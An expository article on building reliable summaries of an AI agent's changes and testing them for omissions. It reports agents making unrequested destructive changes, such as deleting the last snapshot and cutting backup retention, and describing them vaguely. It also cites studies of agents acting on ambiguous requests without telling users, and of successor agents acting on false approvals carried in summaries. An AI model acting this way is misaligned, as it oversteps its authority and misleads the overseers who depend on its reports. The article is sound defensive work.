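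Even a small error rate matters when every item has to appear. If a model names each tagged change 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will name all of them in 97% of summaries with three tagged changes, 87% with 14, and 45% with 80. Firmer instructions may not be enough, since Cadet and colleagues told models to list every attack step and some listed fewer than half. A template can also fail, but it fails the same way each time, so testing it with one sample record will reveal the fault.

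A model can also get the facts wrong. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had 13 students play a game loosely based on a hospital ward and then write a report for whoever took over. In one condition, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a handover directly from the game's event log and the student's report. In another, a program turned both sources into structured facts, marked contradictions and removed outdated facts before the same model wrote the handover.

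The two kinds of handover preserved about the same amount of useful information, but the structured ones contained much less misinformation. Bishop and colleagues also estimated the total burden on a successor, counting false information three times as heavily as missing information. The median was 773 units for the direct handovers and 370 for the structured ones. It was lowest, at 275, when the program used only the event log. Nobody actually took over a game, and the researchers chose the factor of three themselves. A model wrote the final text in both conditions, so the study is better evidence for settling the facts before writing than for using templates.

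The agent that made the changes is the least suitable one to write the summary. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which agents received requests that matched more than one record. In one set, where the action was reversible, 12 agents went ahead without asking, and 11 of them told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of those runs.

### The fields of an entry

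Each mandatory entry needs enough detail for the reader to decide what to do without opening the log:

| Field | Where the program gets it | What it prints if the source is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Action and object in the record | The raw record |
| Old and new value | Settings saved before the task, and the record | "Old value not recorded" |
| Where | The provider's inventory | "Environment unknown" |
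| Undo, and until when | The provider's rules for that kind of change | "Unknown; assume it is permanent" |
| Request | The user's own words | "The request doesn't name this change" |
| Record | The record's identifier | Nothing, because every entry has a record |

The undo field should give the deadline as a date and time, because "within 48 hours" makes the reader work out when the period began. It should also reflect how the agent made the change, because the same deletion can be reversible by one route and permanent by another, as at Railway. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's stored context from its effects on the outside world. Anyone can roll back the context by cutting off its end, but this doesn't restore a deleted snapshot. An "undo" button in the agent's own window may only roll back the context.

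A model can propose text for the request field by quoting the words in the user's request that ask for the change. The program then checks that those exact words appear in the request and that they name the object. If either check fails, the program prints the default.

The link to the record lets a suspicious reader check the entry. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that hand work to each other. Each handoff contains references to stored records of the actual change, the evidence, the decisions and the unresolved items, and no message can rewrite those records.

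### Poor and better wording

An agent could describe the web shop's three changes truthfully in either of these ways:

| Change | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Owner role | Adjusted deployment permissions so that the release could finish. | Changed the deployment account's role from "limited" to "owner". |
| Snapshot | Cleaned up old snapshots to free disk space. | Deleted the last weekly database snapshot. |
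| Retention | Optimized backup storage settings. | Cut backup retention from 35 days to 1 day. |

The poor versions describe what the agent was trying to achieve and leave the reader to guess what it did. They also include the agent's judgements, such as "old", which suggests that the snapshot was no longer needed, although it was the only weekly one left. A template with gaps only for the action, object and values keeps such words out. If the reason would help, the program can add it on a separate line labelled "Reason given by the agent".

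The order of the entries also matters. Scalr's *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code*, a guide from a company that sells Terraform management software, advises reviewers to read every deletion and replacement first and warns that a generated summary can omit the one attribute that makes a replacement dangerous. Scalr's reviewer reads the plan before it runs, so nothing is urgent. After the agent has finished, it makes more sense to sort entries of equal severity by how much time is left to undo each change.

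### Four hundred deletions

Suppose that in another task the agent deletes 400 customer invoices, and the rules require the summary to report each deletion. Four hundred separate entries would make the other changes hard to find. "Deleted 400 invoices" would be short, but readers could miss the few that nobody can restore.

Kim and Notkin's *Discovering and Representing Systematic Code Changes* presents the research behind LSdiff, a software engineering method that can help here. LSdiff looks for a rule that covers many changes and lists the exceptions. In plain English, one of its results is that all the methods with a certain name stopped calling a certain database function, except the one in the class NameSvc. By default, a rule must match at least three facts and hold in at least 75% of the cases it applies to.

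In tests on three software projects, these rules covered 75% of the structural differences on average. LSdiff reduced an average change of 997 lines in 16 files to 7 rules and 27 single facts. It prints those leftover facts one by one, so grouping never removes a change from view. One of five professional engineers in a discussion group said, "This 'except' thing is great!" Another doubted that it would help with a lot of random changes, which fairly describes the shop's 120 one-off changes.

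LSdiff's exceptions are places where an expected change didn't happen. With deletions, the reader needs to know about items that the agent did delete but with a worse effect. The program should therefore group mandatory entries only if they have the same action, kind of object, location and answer to the undo question, and then attach any small group that differs in one respect as an exception:

> The agent deleted 400 invoices from the folder "invoices/2024". Until 15 June, the shop can restore 398 of them from the 11 May backup. It can't restore invoices 1042 and 1187, because they have no backup. The full list has 400 records.

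If a group has dozens of exceptions, it is too broad, and the program should split it by another field. Each mandatory entry that remains distinct after grouping keeps its place in the summary.

### Describing everything else

The rest of the summary should give the number of records in each group and the criterion for including them. The description "11,400 package files, each identical to the copy in its package" gives the reader a reason to skip those records, but "120 other one-off changes" does not.

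Counts cover only what the instruments recorded, so the summary also needs a list of what they couldn't record. Bishop and colleagues made such a list for their game, whose event log could show deliveries and movements between rooms, but not conversations or the player's intentions. For the web shop, the list might include rows changed inside the database, data that the agent only read, and the settings of an outside payment service. Some gaps can be hard to spot. For example, Scalr points out that Terraform can trigger actions in other systems without changing any of the objects it manages, so a count of changed objects may miss those actions.

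Wording matters most when there is nothing to report. "No high-risk changes found" would be literally true in all of these situations:

| Situation | Better wording |
|---|---|
| The rules checked every record and tagged none | Rules version 8 checked all 12,000 records and tagged none. |
| The tagging program stopped early | Rules version 8 checked 7,300 of 12,000 records. The other 4,700 are unchecked. |
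| The log was running and contains no changes | The cloud project's log was running from 13:00 to 15:00 and contains no changes. |
| The log never arrived | No log arrived from the cloud project. The agent may have made changes there. |

The first wording means only that no record matched a rule. Only the third supports the conclusion that nothing happened, and then just for that project during those two hours.

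### Statements that someone approved a change

A false statement of approval can be worse than none, because a reader who sees the word "approved" has little reason to look further. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied such statements when another agent reads them. When an agent's history gets too long for its model, the agent often summarizes its work so far, and a fresh instance, the successor, continues from the summary.

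Chu ran small open models on invented office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of which actions were allowed, which were forbidden, and which needed a named person's approval. The successor received the summary and general instructions, but not the earlier history or the user's request. A simple program flagged some summaries, and two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 read those. On fresh tasks, both instances agreed that there was a false statement of permission in 14 of 1,094 summaries by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (1.3%) and 1 of 1,044 by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (0.1%).

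In one case, a person approved a renaming and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary by gpt-oss-20b mentioned the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but not the withdrawal. The successor carried out the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false statement with neutral filler and reran the successor from the same point, it carried out the renaming in none of four runs.

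Chu did the same with 30 summaries, four runs each:

| What the successor received | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The original summary | 24 of 120 |
| The summary with the false statements replaced | 7 of 120 |
| The summary with other sentences replaced | 25 of 120 |
| The full history | 0 of 120 |

The improvement came entirely from ten summaries by gpt-oss-20b. The three by Qwen3-8B had led to no unauthorized actions even with the false statements. Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and neither was statistically significant alone. In a later set, unauthorized actions occurred in 17 of 48 runs with the false statements and 11 of 48 with the statements replaced, a difference that could be due to chance. Two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, also wrote 12 summaries with false permissions, but their successors never acted on them. Eleven of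 the 12 came from one task on which even gpt-oss-20b had rarely taken unauthorized actions, so this doesn't show that larger models are safe. The study is good evidence that a false approval can mislead a small model, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial agents.

Of 42 false permissions on the main test tasks, 18 followed a withdrawn approval, and only 5 of those 18 summaries mentioned the withdrawal. Another 21 followed a remark by someone with no power to approve, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". In an earlier set, most of the false permissions came from applying an approval for one record to others or treating a pending request as approved.

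A correction placed beside a false approval may not be enough. When Chu planted false approvals in summaries, successors took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end reduced this only to 42, while replacing the planted sentence reduced it to 1. The program that assembles a change summary should therefore remove any statement about approval from the model's account. It should print approvals only from the system that stores them, with the name, the object and every relevant time:

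> Approval: J. Ruiz approved this change at 13:40 and withdrew the approval at 13:55. The agent made the change at 14:12.

If there is no matching approval, the line should read "none on record". A change isn't approved just because the system allowed it, since an agent's account often has more permissions than the task needs. Under the sensible standard in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, an earlier decision counts as a match only if its object, conditions, scope and version are the same.

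An agent that continues the work should check its permissions again before it acts, even if the summary is good. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested agents on 64 handoff notes, only 4.7% of which preserved a restriction from the original task. Agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. With a visible authorization check at the moment of action, they took it in 1.6% of runs, even though the notes were no better.

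### The finished summary

For the web shop, assume that the agent worked on the afternoon of 12 May and that the provider deletes expired backups at 02:00 each night. The program and the model would then produce this:

```
CHECK THESE 3 CHANGES

1. CRITICAL: Cut backup retention from 35 days to 1 day.
   Where:     live database, project "shop"
   Undo:      completely until 02:00 on 13 May; after that,
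              the older daily copies are gone for good
   Request:   doesn't name this change
   Approval:  none on record
   Record:    cloud-0611

2. CRITICAL: Changed the deployment account's role from
   "limited" to "owner".
   Where:     project "shop"
   Undo:      the role at any time, but not what the account
              has done as owner since 14:12 on 12 May
   Request:   doesn't name this change
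   Approval:  none on record
   Record:    cloud-0583

3. CRITICAL: Deleted the last weekly database snapshot.
   Where:     live database, project "shop"
   Undo:      the shop can't; ask the provider today
   Request:   doesn't name this change
   Approval:  none on record
   Record:    cloud-0597

OTHER TAGGED CHANGES (2)
   High:      renamed a file in the log folder
   Medium:    changed a login script (the banner)

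CHANGES THAT NO RULE COVERS (115)
   Full list: unrecognized.txt

ROUTINE CHANGES (11,880)
   11,400 package files, identical to the copies in the packages
   480 restarts and cache refreshes
   Written by a language model: The agent upgraded the
   packages on the shop's servers and restarted the
   services that use them.

COVERAGE
   Rules version 8 checked all 12,000 records from the
   servers and the cloud project, 13:00 to 15:00 on 12 May.
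   Not recorded: rows changed inside the database, data the
   agent only read, the payment service's settings, and
   anything that ran after 15:00.
```

The retention setting comes first because the owner can still save the older copies if they act before 02:00.

The new summary is several times as long as the agent's 44-word summary. If there is room for only a few lines, the program can print the first sentence of each critical entry, the undo deadline for the retention setting, and a link to the rest. The program leaves out the agent's statements that the servers passed their health checks and that test orders go through, because no change record supports them, but it could add them under the heading "Reported by the agent, not checked".

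## Checking for omissions and testing with planted changes

A program writes the mandatory entries in the web shop's finished summary, so the language model can't drop them. But they can still go missing if a template fails on an unusual value, a chat tool cuts off a long message, or another agent condenses the summary before passing it on. The shop should therefore check the text the reader receives, and this check can be exact for mandatory entries.

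### Matching record identifiers

Each mandatory entry includes the identifier of its change record, such as "cloud-0611". The tagging program saves the identifiers of all mandatory records, and a checker looks for each one in the delivered summary. If M is the set of identifiers that must appear and S is the set that does appear, the omissions are

M \ S = every identifier in M that is not in S

For the shop, M contains cloud-0583, cloud-0597 and cloud-0611. If the message breaks off after the second entry, the checker reports that cloud-0597, the deleted snapshot, is missing. The shop can then hold back the summary until someone repairs it.

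The checker has to match whole identifiers, because a search for "cloud-061" would also match "cloud-0611". If one entry covers 400 deleted invoices, the checker has to open the attached list and find all 400. It should also look for identifiers in the summary that aren't in the log, which would expose invented entries. Finally, it should confirm that the group counts add up to the total (3 + 2 + 115 + 11,880 = 12,000).

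An identifier in the summary shows that a record has an entry, but not that the entry is right. A checker that looks for identifiers would pass "Adjusted backup settings (cloud-0611)", which doesn't say what changed. If the agent had cut backup retention from 35 days to 1 day, the checker would also pass "Raised backup retention from 1 day to 35 days (cloud-0611)", even if it looked for both numbers. When a template wrote the entry, the checker can regenerate it from the log and compare the two texts character by character, but this doesn't work for a sentence that a model phrased freely.

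Any mistake in the tagging also carries over to the check. If no rule matches the deleted snapshot, M contains only two identifiers, and the check passes because both are in the summary. Catching this omission requires judging which unlisted changes matter. The obvious way to do that is to have a second language model read the log and the summary and report what is missing.

### Asking a language model what is missing

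*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of this task. Each of 14 models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and the changed lines of GitHub pull requests. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of missing lines they found with the share of their answers that were right.

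The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. But when the researchers added stray lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which picks out relevant words in the input, because a gap contains no words to pick out. In support of this, marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised one model's score on pull requests from 35.7% to 64.9%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may do poorly on a log of 12,000 records with three important ones left out.

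Newer results are better but sparse. The benchmark's site, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has only models from 2025 at the top of its ranking. However, *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a format for describing machine learning evaluations, includes a re-run of the benchmark. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists its scores as 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on pull requests. The page lists the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to believe because the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about 73% on poems.

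The pull request score understates how well the model found missing lines. *Croissant Tasks* reports that the 887 examples were missing an average of 3.77 lines each, while the model listed an average of 13.10, and that 8,277 of the lines it listed were not missing. These figures imply that the model found nearly all of the roughly 3,340 missing lines and scored badly because about seven in ten of the lines it listed were false alarms. With a more general prompt, it produced 20,071 false alarms and found about 93% of the missing lines.

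So at least one model can now find plain deletions, but it also raises many false alarms. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve the whole benchmark by comparing lines. A model is worth using only when the summary rewords its source and the lines no longer match.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied that harder case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a twin that had a single error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. A judge, meaning a second language model that looks for faults, read the transcript and scored each note. The researchers tried eight judge designs and measured how often each scored the faulty note below its twin, counting ties as half. The rate ranged from 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, and from 50%, the rate expected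 from guessing, to 63% for omissions.

None of the eight judge designs could separate notes with omissions from correct ones at a tolerable rate of false alarms when the judge was given only one note, as it would be in practice. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how many notes the judges flagged, but didn't make them much better at telling the two kinds apart.

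It helped more to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt with the same instructions and room to reason caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed nearly two thirds. The eight simple judges ran without reasoning, and a judge from another model family did somewhat better on single notes, so the exact rates may not hold for other models. The lead author's company also runs judges of this kind. Still, it makes sense that checking one fact at a time works better, because it gives the model something definite to look for.

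Change records suit this method well because each record is already a single fact, so nobody has to extract it. But the checker also needs a way to identify which facts matter. One version that Fox and colleagues tried checked about 62 facts per consultation and wrongly flagged 98.7% of the correct notes, because no doctor writes down everything a patient mentions. A good summary of the shop's upgrade also leaves out thousands of records.

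### COVERAGE-TRACE and the problem of paraphrase

It is hard to tell whether a reworded summary covers even a single fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't involve asking a model to judge. The test alters the fact in the source, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes.

Suppose the log records a cut in backup retention from 35 days to 1, and the method changes it to an increase from 35 days to 60. The summary "Cut backup retention to 1 day" should now be less probable, because the log contradicts it. The probability of "Upgraded the packages" should hardly change. For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the method calculates

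ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × sum of log p(token | X and the earlier tokens of S)

and then compares the original source X with the altered source X′:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests an omission. The method averages Δ over up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary stated a fact and the other left it out or made it vague. Methods were scored by AUROC, the probability that a random summary with an omission is ranked as more suspicious than a random one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across four open models, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best competing method that used only the text. When the researchers shuffled the alterations so that they no longer matched the right fact,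 the scores for single replacements fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the fact in question.

The method also responds to wording. Karkehabadi and colleagues replaced the facts with paraphrases that kept the meaning, then subtracted the effect of the paraphrases. The score fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 for the method with one replacement to between 0.591 and 0.624, although the comparison is slightly uneven because four of the 80 pairs had no usable paraphrase. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the ranking of a pair. For the shop, the method might work when a summary says "retention" but work poorly when it says "Daily backups now expire after 24 hours".

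The method also needs someone to name the fact first, and how to choose that fact is outside its scope. Once the shop has named a change, the identifier check takes less work and is exact. COVERAGE-TRACE would be useful mainly for text that a model wrote freely, without identifiers.

### Learning which omissions matter

Medical researchers have studied the importance of omissions for longer. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) weights each omission by its effect on a decision. The system extracts facts from a doctor-patient conversation, and GPT-4 lists up to ten possible diagnoses. An omitted fact gets a weight of 1 if it is critical to that list, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

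A second weight reflects how unusual the evidence is. If n facts point to the same underlying mechanism, each gets 1/n. For each omitted fact, the system takes the larger of the two weights, then adds up the results. Eating iceberg lettuce is normally a trivial detail about a patient, but if it is the only fact that suggests a Listeria infection, its weight is 1. The same rule would give one of five equivalent snapshots in the shop's backups a weight of 0.2, and the last remaining snapshot a weight of 1.

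Three doctors reviewed 330 of the system's judgements. They agreed with the system on whether a fact was missing in 80% of cases and on how important the fact was in 89.3%. They saw some of GPT-4's answers before giving their own, so these figures may be too high. For summaries by GPT-4, the omission score did not correlate significantly with word overlap, which is consistent with word overlap being a weak measure for rare changes.

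*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses clinicians' past summaries to estimate which sentences in a patient's notes are important. A language model labelled 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital stays according to whether the clinician's summary of the stay reflected them. A smaller model then learned to predict these labels. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks all the sentences in the notes, and a language model checks whether the machine-written summary covers the top 100. Those it doesn't cover are the candidate omissions.

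Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had proposed them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary for OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 for a system in which a language model judged importance. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 for OmitEHR and 0.68 for the other system. This supports learning what matters from past behaviour rather than asking a model to judge it.

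However, the review measured only what share of the candidates were real omissions, so it doesn't show how many omissions the system missed. The top 100 contained only 52% of the sentences labelled as important, and the checker doesn't examine anything outside it. Lin and colleagues also didn't plant any false candidates, so it's unclear how readily the clinicians would have confirmed one.

OmitEHR depends on years of expert summaries, each paired with the complete record behind it, and few companies are likely to have these. Administrators write change tickets and incident reports, but a ticket usually describes a plan, and an incident report covers only changes that caused trouble, so neither shows which of 12,000 records an expert would have picked out. Medicine also has a common next step, the diagnosis, for judging how much a missing fact matters. The reader of a change summary may accept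 the work, undo a change, call the provider or look for an intruder, and each decision depends on different facts.

Even medicine's archive is flawed. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, most commonly a missing fact. A system that learns from such notes will also learn to leave out what clinicians leave out. The problem would be worse in system administration, because even a large archive would contain few cases of an agent deleting the last weekly snapshot.

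But administrators can copy the shop's system, make a dangerous change on the copy, and check whether the summary includes it. Doctors can't run the same test, because a hospital can't repeat a patient's stay with one fact changed.

### Planting changes in test records

A planted change is a known high-consequence change that a tester adds in order to see whether the summary reports it. For the shop, one trial has four steps:

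1. Run an ordinary upgrade on a spare copy of the system and keep the log.
2. Restore the copy, run the same upgrade again, and make one dangerous change along the way.
3. Produce a summary from each log.
4. Check whether the second summary reports the planted change and whether the first raises a false flag.

The first log serves the same purpose as the correct twin in the consultation study. Without it, a program that marked every change as critical would get a perfect score.

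Making the planted change for real is better than typing a record of it into the log. A typed record doesn't test whether the instruments capture the change, and the tester may write it more clearly than the provider would. Real changes take longer, so a sensible compromise is to make each kind of change for real a few times and copy the resulting records into other logs.

The trials should vary in everything that might affect the result:

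| What varies | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | The 12 kinds on the shop's list | Each depends on a different rule |
| Position in the log | Beginning, middle, end | A program that cuts off a long log loses its end |
| Routine records | 100, 1,000, 12,000, 50,000 | A change may survive in a short log only |
| Task | Five different tasks | One task may be unusually easy |

Three positions, four amounts of routine noise and five tasks make 60 trials for each kind of change, or 720 in all. Most trials should contain a single planted change, since the benchmark with missing lines suggests that a lone omission is harder to notice. A few extra trials should contain a dozen or more planted changes, to test what happens when mandatory entries outnumber the usual lines.

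A planted change can leave traces that the tester didn't intend. Fox and colleagues had the reverse problem when they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Only 71 of their 126 attempts passed inspection. The rest failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In the shop's log, deleting a snapshot might also cause a nightly backup check to fail. The tester needs to decide beforehand whether a summary that mentions only the failed check counts as reporting the deletion. It should count only if the reader could learn from it that the snapshot is gone.

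Misses should then have separate totals for each severity. The shop's list has five critical kinds of change, five high and two medium, and a test might end like this (the misses are invented):

| Severity | Planted | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| High | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Medium | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| All | 720 | 48 | 6.7% |

A program that missed only 48 changes, all of them critical, would have the same overall miss rate of 6.7%, but it would miss 16% of the changes that could ruin the shop.

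### How many trials are enough

Suppose a summarizer misses a share p of the planted changes. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a single miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.0485. A summarizer that misses 5% or more would therefore pass 59 trials in a row less than 5% of the time, and testers express this by saying that 59 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. To find the number of trials for another rate, set the expression to 0.05 and solve for n:

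n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, no misses | Trials needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

For small rates, the number of trials needed without a miss is about 3 divided by the rate. One miss in 59 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to about 7.8%.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the agent makes high-consequence changes. If it makes one a week, a 5% miss rate means two or three go unreported each year, and a 1% rate means about one every two years.

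*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to limit missed omissions in medical summaries. Its tool marks source sentences that are probably important and probably missing from the summary. It is designed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unmarked. This requires at least 19 labelled examples, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. The guarantee also requires a lot of reading, because the tool marked between 26% and 72% of the source sentences across five kinds of medical document. Even 26% of the shop's log would be more than 3,000 records.

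All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Tagging rules give the same result every time, so running one log through them 59 times is really one trial. A language model's answers do vary, but in the consultation study the simple judges still gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. Repeated runs on one log measure how steady the model is on that log and give little information about others. Fox and colleagues therefore treat all the notes from one consultation as related when they calculate their margins of error. The shop should do the same with all the trials from one task, so its five tasks are too few to support a firm claim about tasks in general.

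### Why one kind of change says little about another

Suppose a tester runs 60 trials without a miss, but 55 of them plant an owner role and only five plant a cut in backup retention. The overall result supports a miss rate below 5% for that mixture. For retention alone, the five trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. If the agent's real work involves storage more often than permissions, the overall figure is misleading.

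Test results probably differ widely between kinds of change, because the changes can have little in common. For example, a new owner role and a shorter retention period come from different services, match different rules and use different words.

Studies of omission show the same unevenness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning, scored 96.0% on missing numbers and 40.0% on missing lines of code. With one replacement, COVERAGE-TRACE reached an AUROC of 0.888 for quantities but only 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions, although each group was small. In the consultation study, the best of the eight judges ranked 69% of pairs correctly when a fact was missing from the note entirely and 53% when the note still mentioned it elsewhere.

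The tester should therefore calculate a separate limit for each kind of change. The 60 trials per kind in the shop's plan are just enough for the 5% level. Reaching the 1% level for all five critical kinds would take 1,495 trials without a miss, which is practical only if a program sets up the copies and scores the results.

### Finding the stage that lost a change

A miss in the finished summary doesn't reveal what to repair. Since the tester knows the identifier of the planted record, a program can look for it in the raw log and then after every stage. The following invented results are for 300 planted changes that did reach the log:

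| Stage | What the program checks | Arrived | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The record has the right tag | 300 | 6 |
| Grouping | Its entry covers only changes of the same kind | 294 | 0 |
| Selection | The entry is in the list for the writer | 294 | 3 |
| Wording | The text gives the right object and effect | 291 | 9 |

Of the 300 changes, 282 survive. The total of 18 misses doesn't show what to fix, because the fix depends on where each change was lost. Rewriting the model's prompt could prevent at most nine of the misses. Preventing the six at tagging requires a better rule. The three at selection point to a programming error if those changes were mandatory, because mandatory entries have reserved places.

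A loss at an early stage also hides faults in later stages. *ABSENTIA* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its tool, which searches web applications for faulty access controls. The tool first lists the application's routes (the addresses it responds to), and any route missing from that list is left out of all later analysis. Similarly, the six untagged changes never tested the grouping, selection or wording. The tester should tag those six correctly by hand and send them through the remaining stages, since repairing the rule might otherwise only move the loss to a later stage.

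The recipe that flagged 98.7% of correct consultation notes shows how useful this can be. Its final output was worthless, but Fox and colleagues found that its fact-by-fact results before the last step ranked 82% of the omission pairs correctly, better than any judge that read the note as a whole. Checking individual facts worked, and the fault was in the final rule, which flagged a note if any fact was missing.

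### When the test favours the rules

If the person who wrote the shop's rules also chooses the planted changes, an excellent result shows only that the rules do what their author intended.

Fox and colleagues faced a version of this objection, because they built their test by listing the facts in each transcript and their best methods also work by listing facts. They reply that the recipe with separately written prompts performed about as well on the individual facts. They also showed a physician ten notes on which their step-by-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with their method every time. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the physician was one of the paper's authors.

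Someone who hasn't read the shop's rules should choose the planted changes. Real incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, are a good source because nobody designed them around those rules. User complaints, which supplied some of the cases in AgentMonBench, are another.

Some planted changes should be of kinds that no rule was written for. The summary passes if such a change appears in the list of unrecognized records, and fails if a routine rule has matched it. These results need their own total, because a high score on the changes that rules do cover would otherwise hide them.

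Repairs can spoil a test as well. When the owner changes a rule after a miss, the missed change becomes an example the system has already seen. If the owner keeps repairing and rerunning until 59 trials pass, the formula no longer applies. The final trials have to come from a set that nobody used for repairs. In the consultation study, a prompt found by automatic search scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the cases used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on cases kept aside.

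Even a fair planted test is artificial. When Fox and colleagues moved from their constructed notes to 261 real ones from commercial products, none of their thresholds for flagging a note carried over. After adjustment, their single-prompt method still detected more omissions than the best ordinary judge, with half the false alarms. The shop should therefore also check some real tasks by hand. Safe grouping reduces the upgrade's 12,000 records to 122 entries, so an administrator can read them all before opening the summary and write down which changes it should mention.

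## How many flagged changes a reader will examine

The shop's owner can accept the work without noticing that the snapshot was deleted, even if the summary says so near the top. Whether a reader notices a warning depends partly on how many other warnings surround it and how many earlier ones turned out to be harmless.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor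 recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, about 17% did. After 50 or more prompts, the figure was about 5%.

With this many testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way, but it may not match how people behave at work. Testers with no code of their own at risk may click more freely, while those who know they are under evaluation may take more care. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

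Anthropic also had an interest in a poor human score, because it published the study to justify a new default in which an automated check replaces most of these prompts. Still, the result is consistent with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

A permission prompt blocks the work until the user answers, so approving is the quickest way to continue. A summary arrives once and can state the effects of the changes in plain words, with the worst first, but nobody has to read it. Because of these differences, the 13.6% is not an estimate of how many readers would notice the deleted snapshot. The fall over a session is more relevant, because readers of a long list of flagged changes also have to make one judgement after another, nearly all with the same answer.

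### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. (An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% for prompts.) Users reject plans 13 times as often as prompts, possibly because they read plans more carefully.

The approval rates don't show how closely people review. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a reviewer who approves 97% could be paying close attention or none. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design or wanting to continue the conversation. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful already. The tester study is better evidence about attention, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

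The comparison suggests that people may engage more with one account of a whole task than with dozens of fragments, an idea worth testing. A change summary is more like a plan in this respect.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for two decades. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 observers to look for targets in images loosely resembling airport baggage scans. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

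In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff replicated the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays for a tool among other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, the group without that key missed 31% of the tools, while the group with it missed 27% at first and 10% after corrections. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the usual "no tool" key. Someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands could easily make the same mistake with a harmful one.

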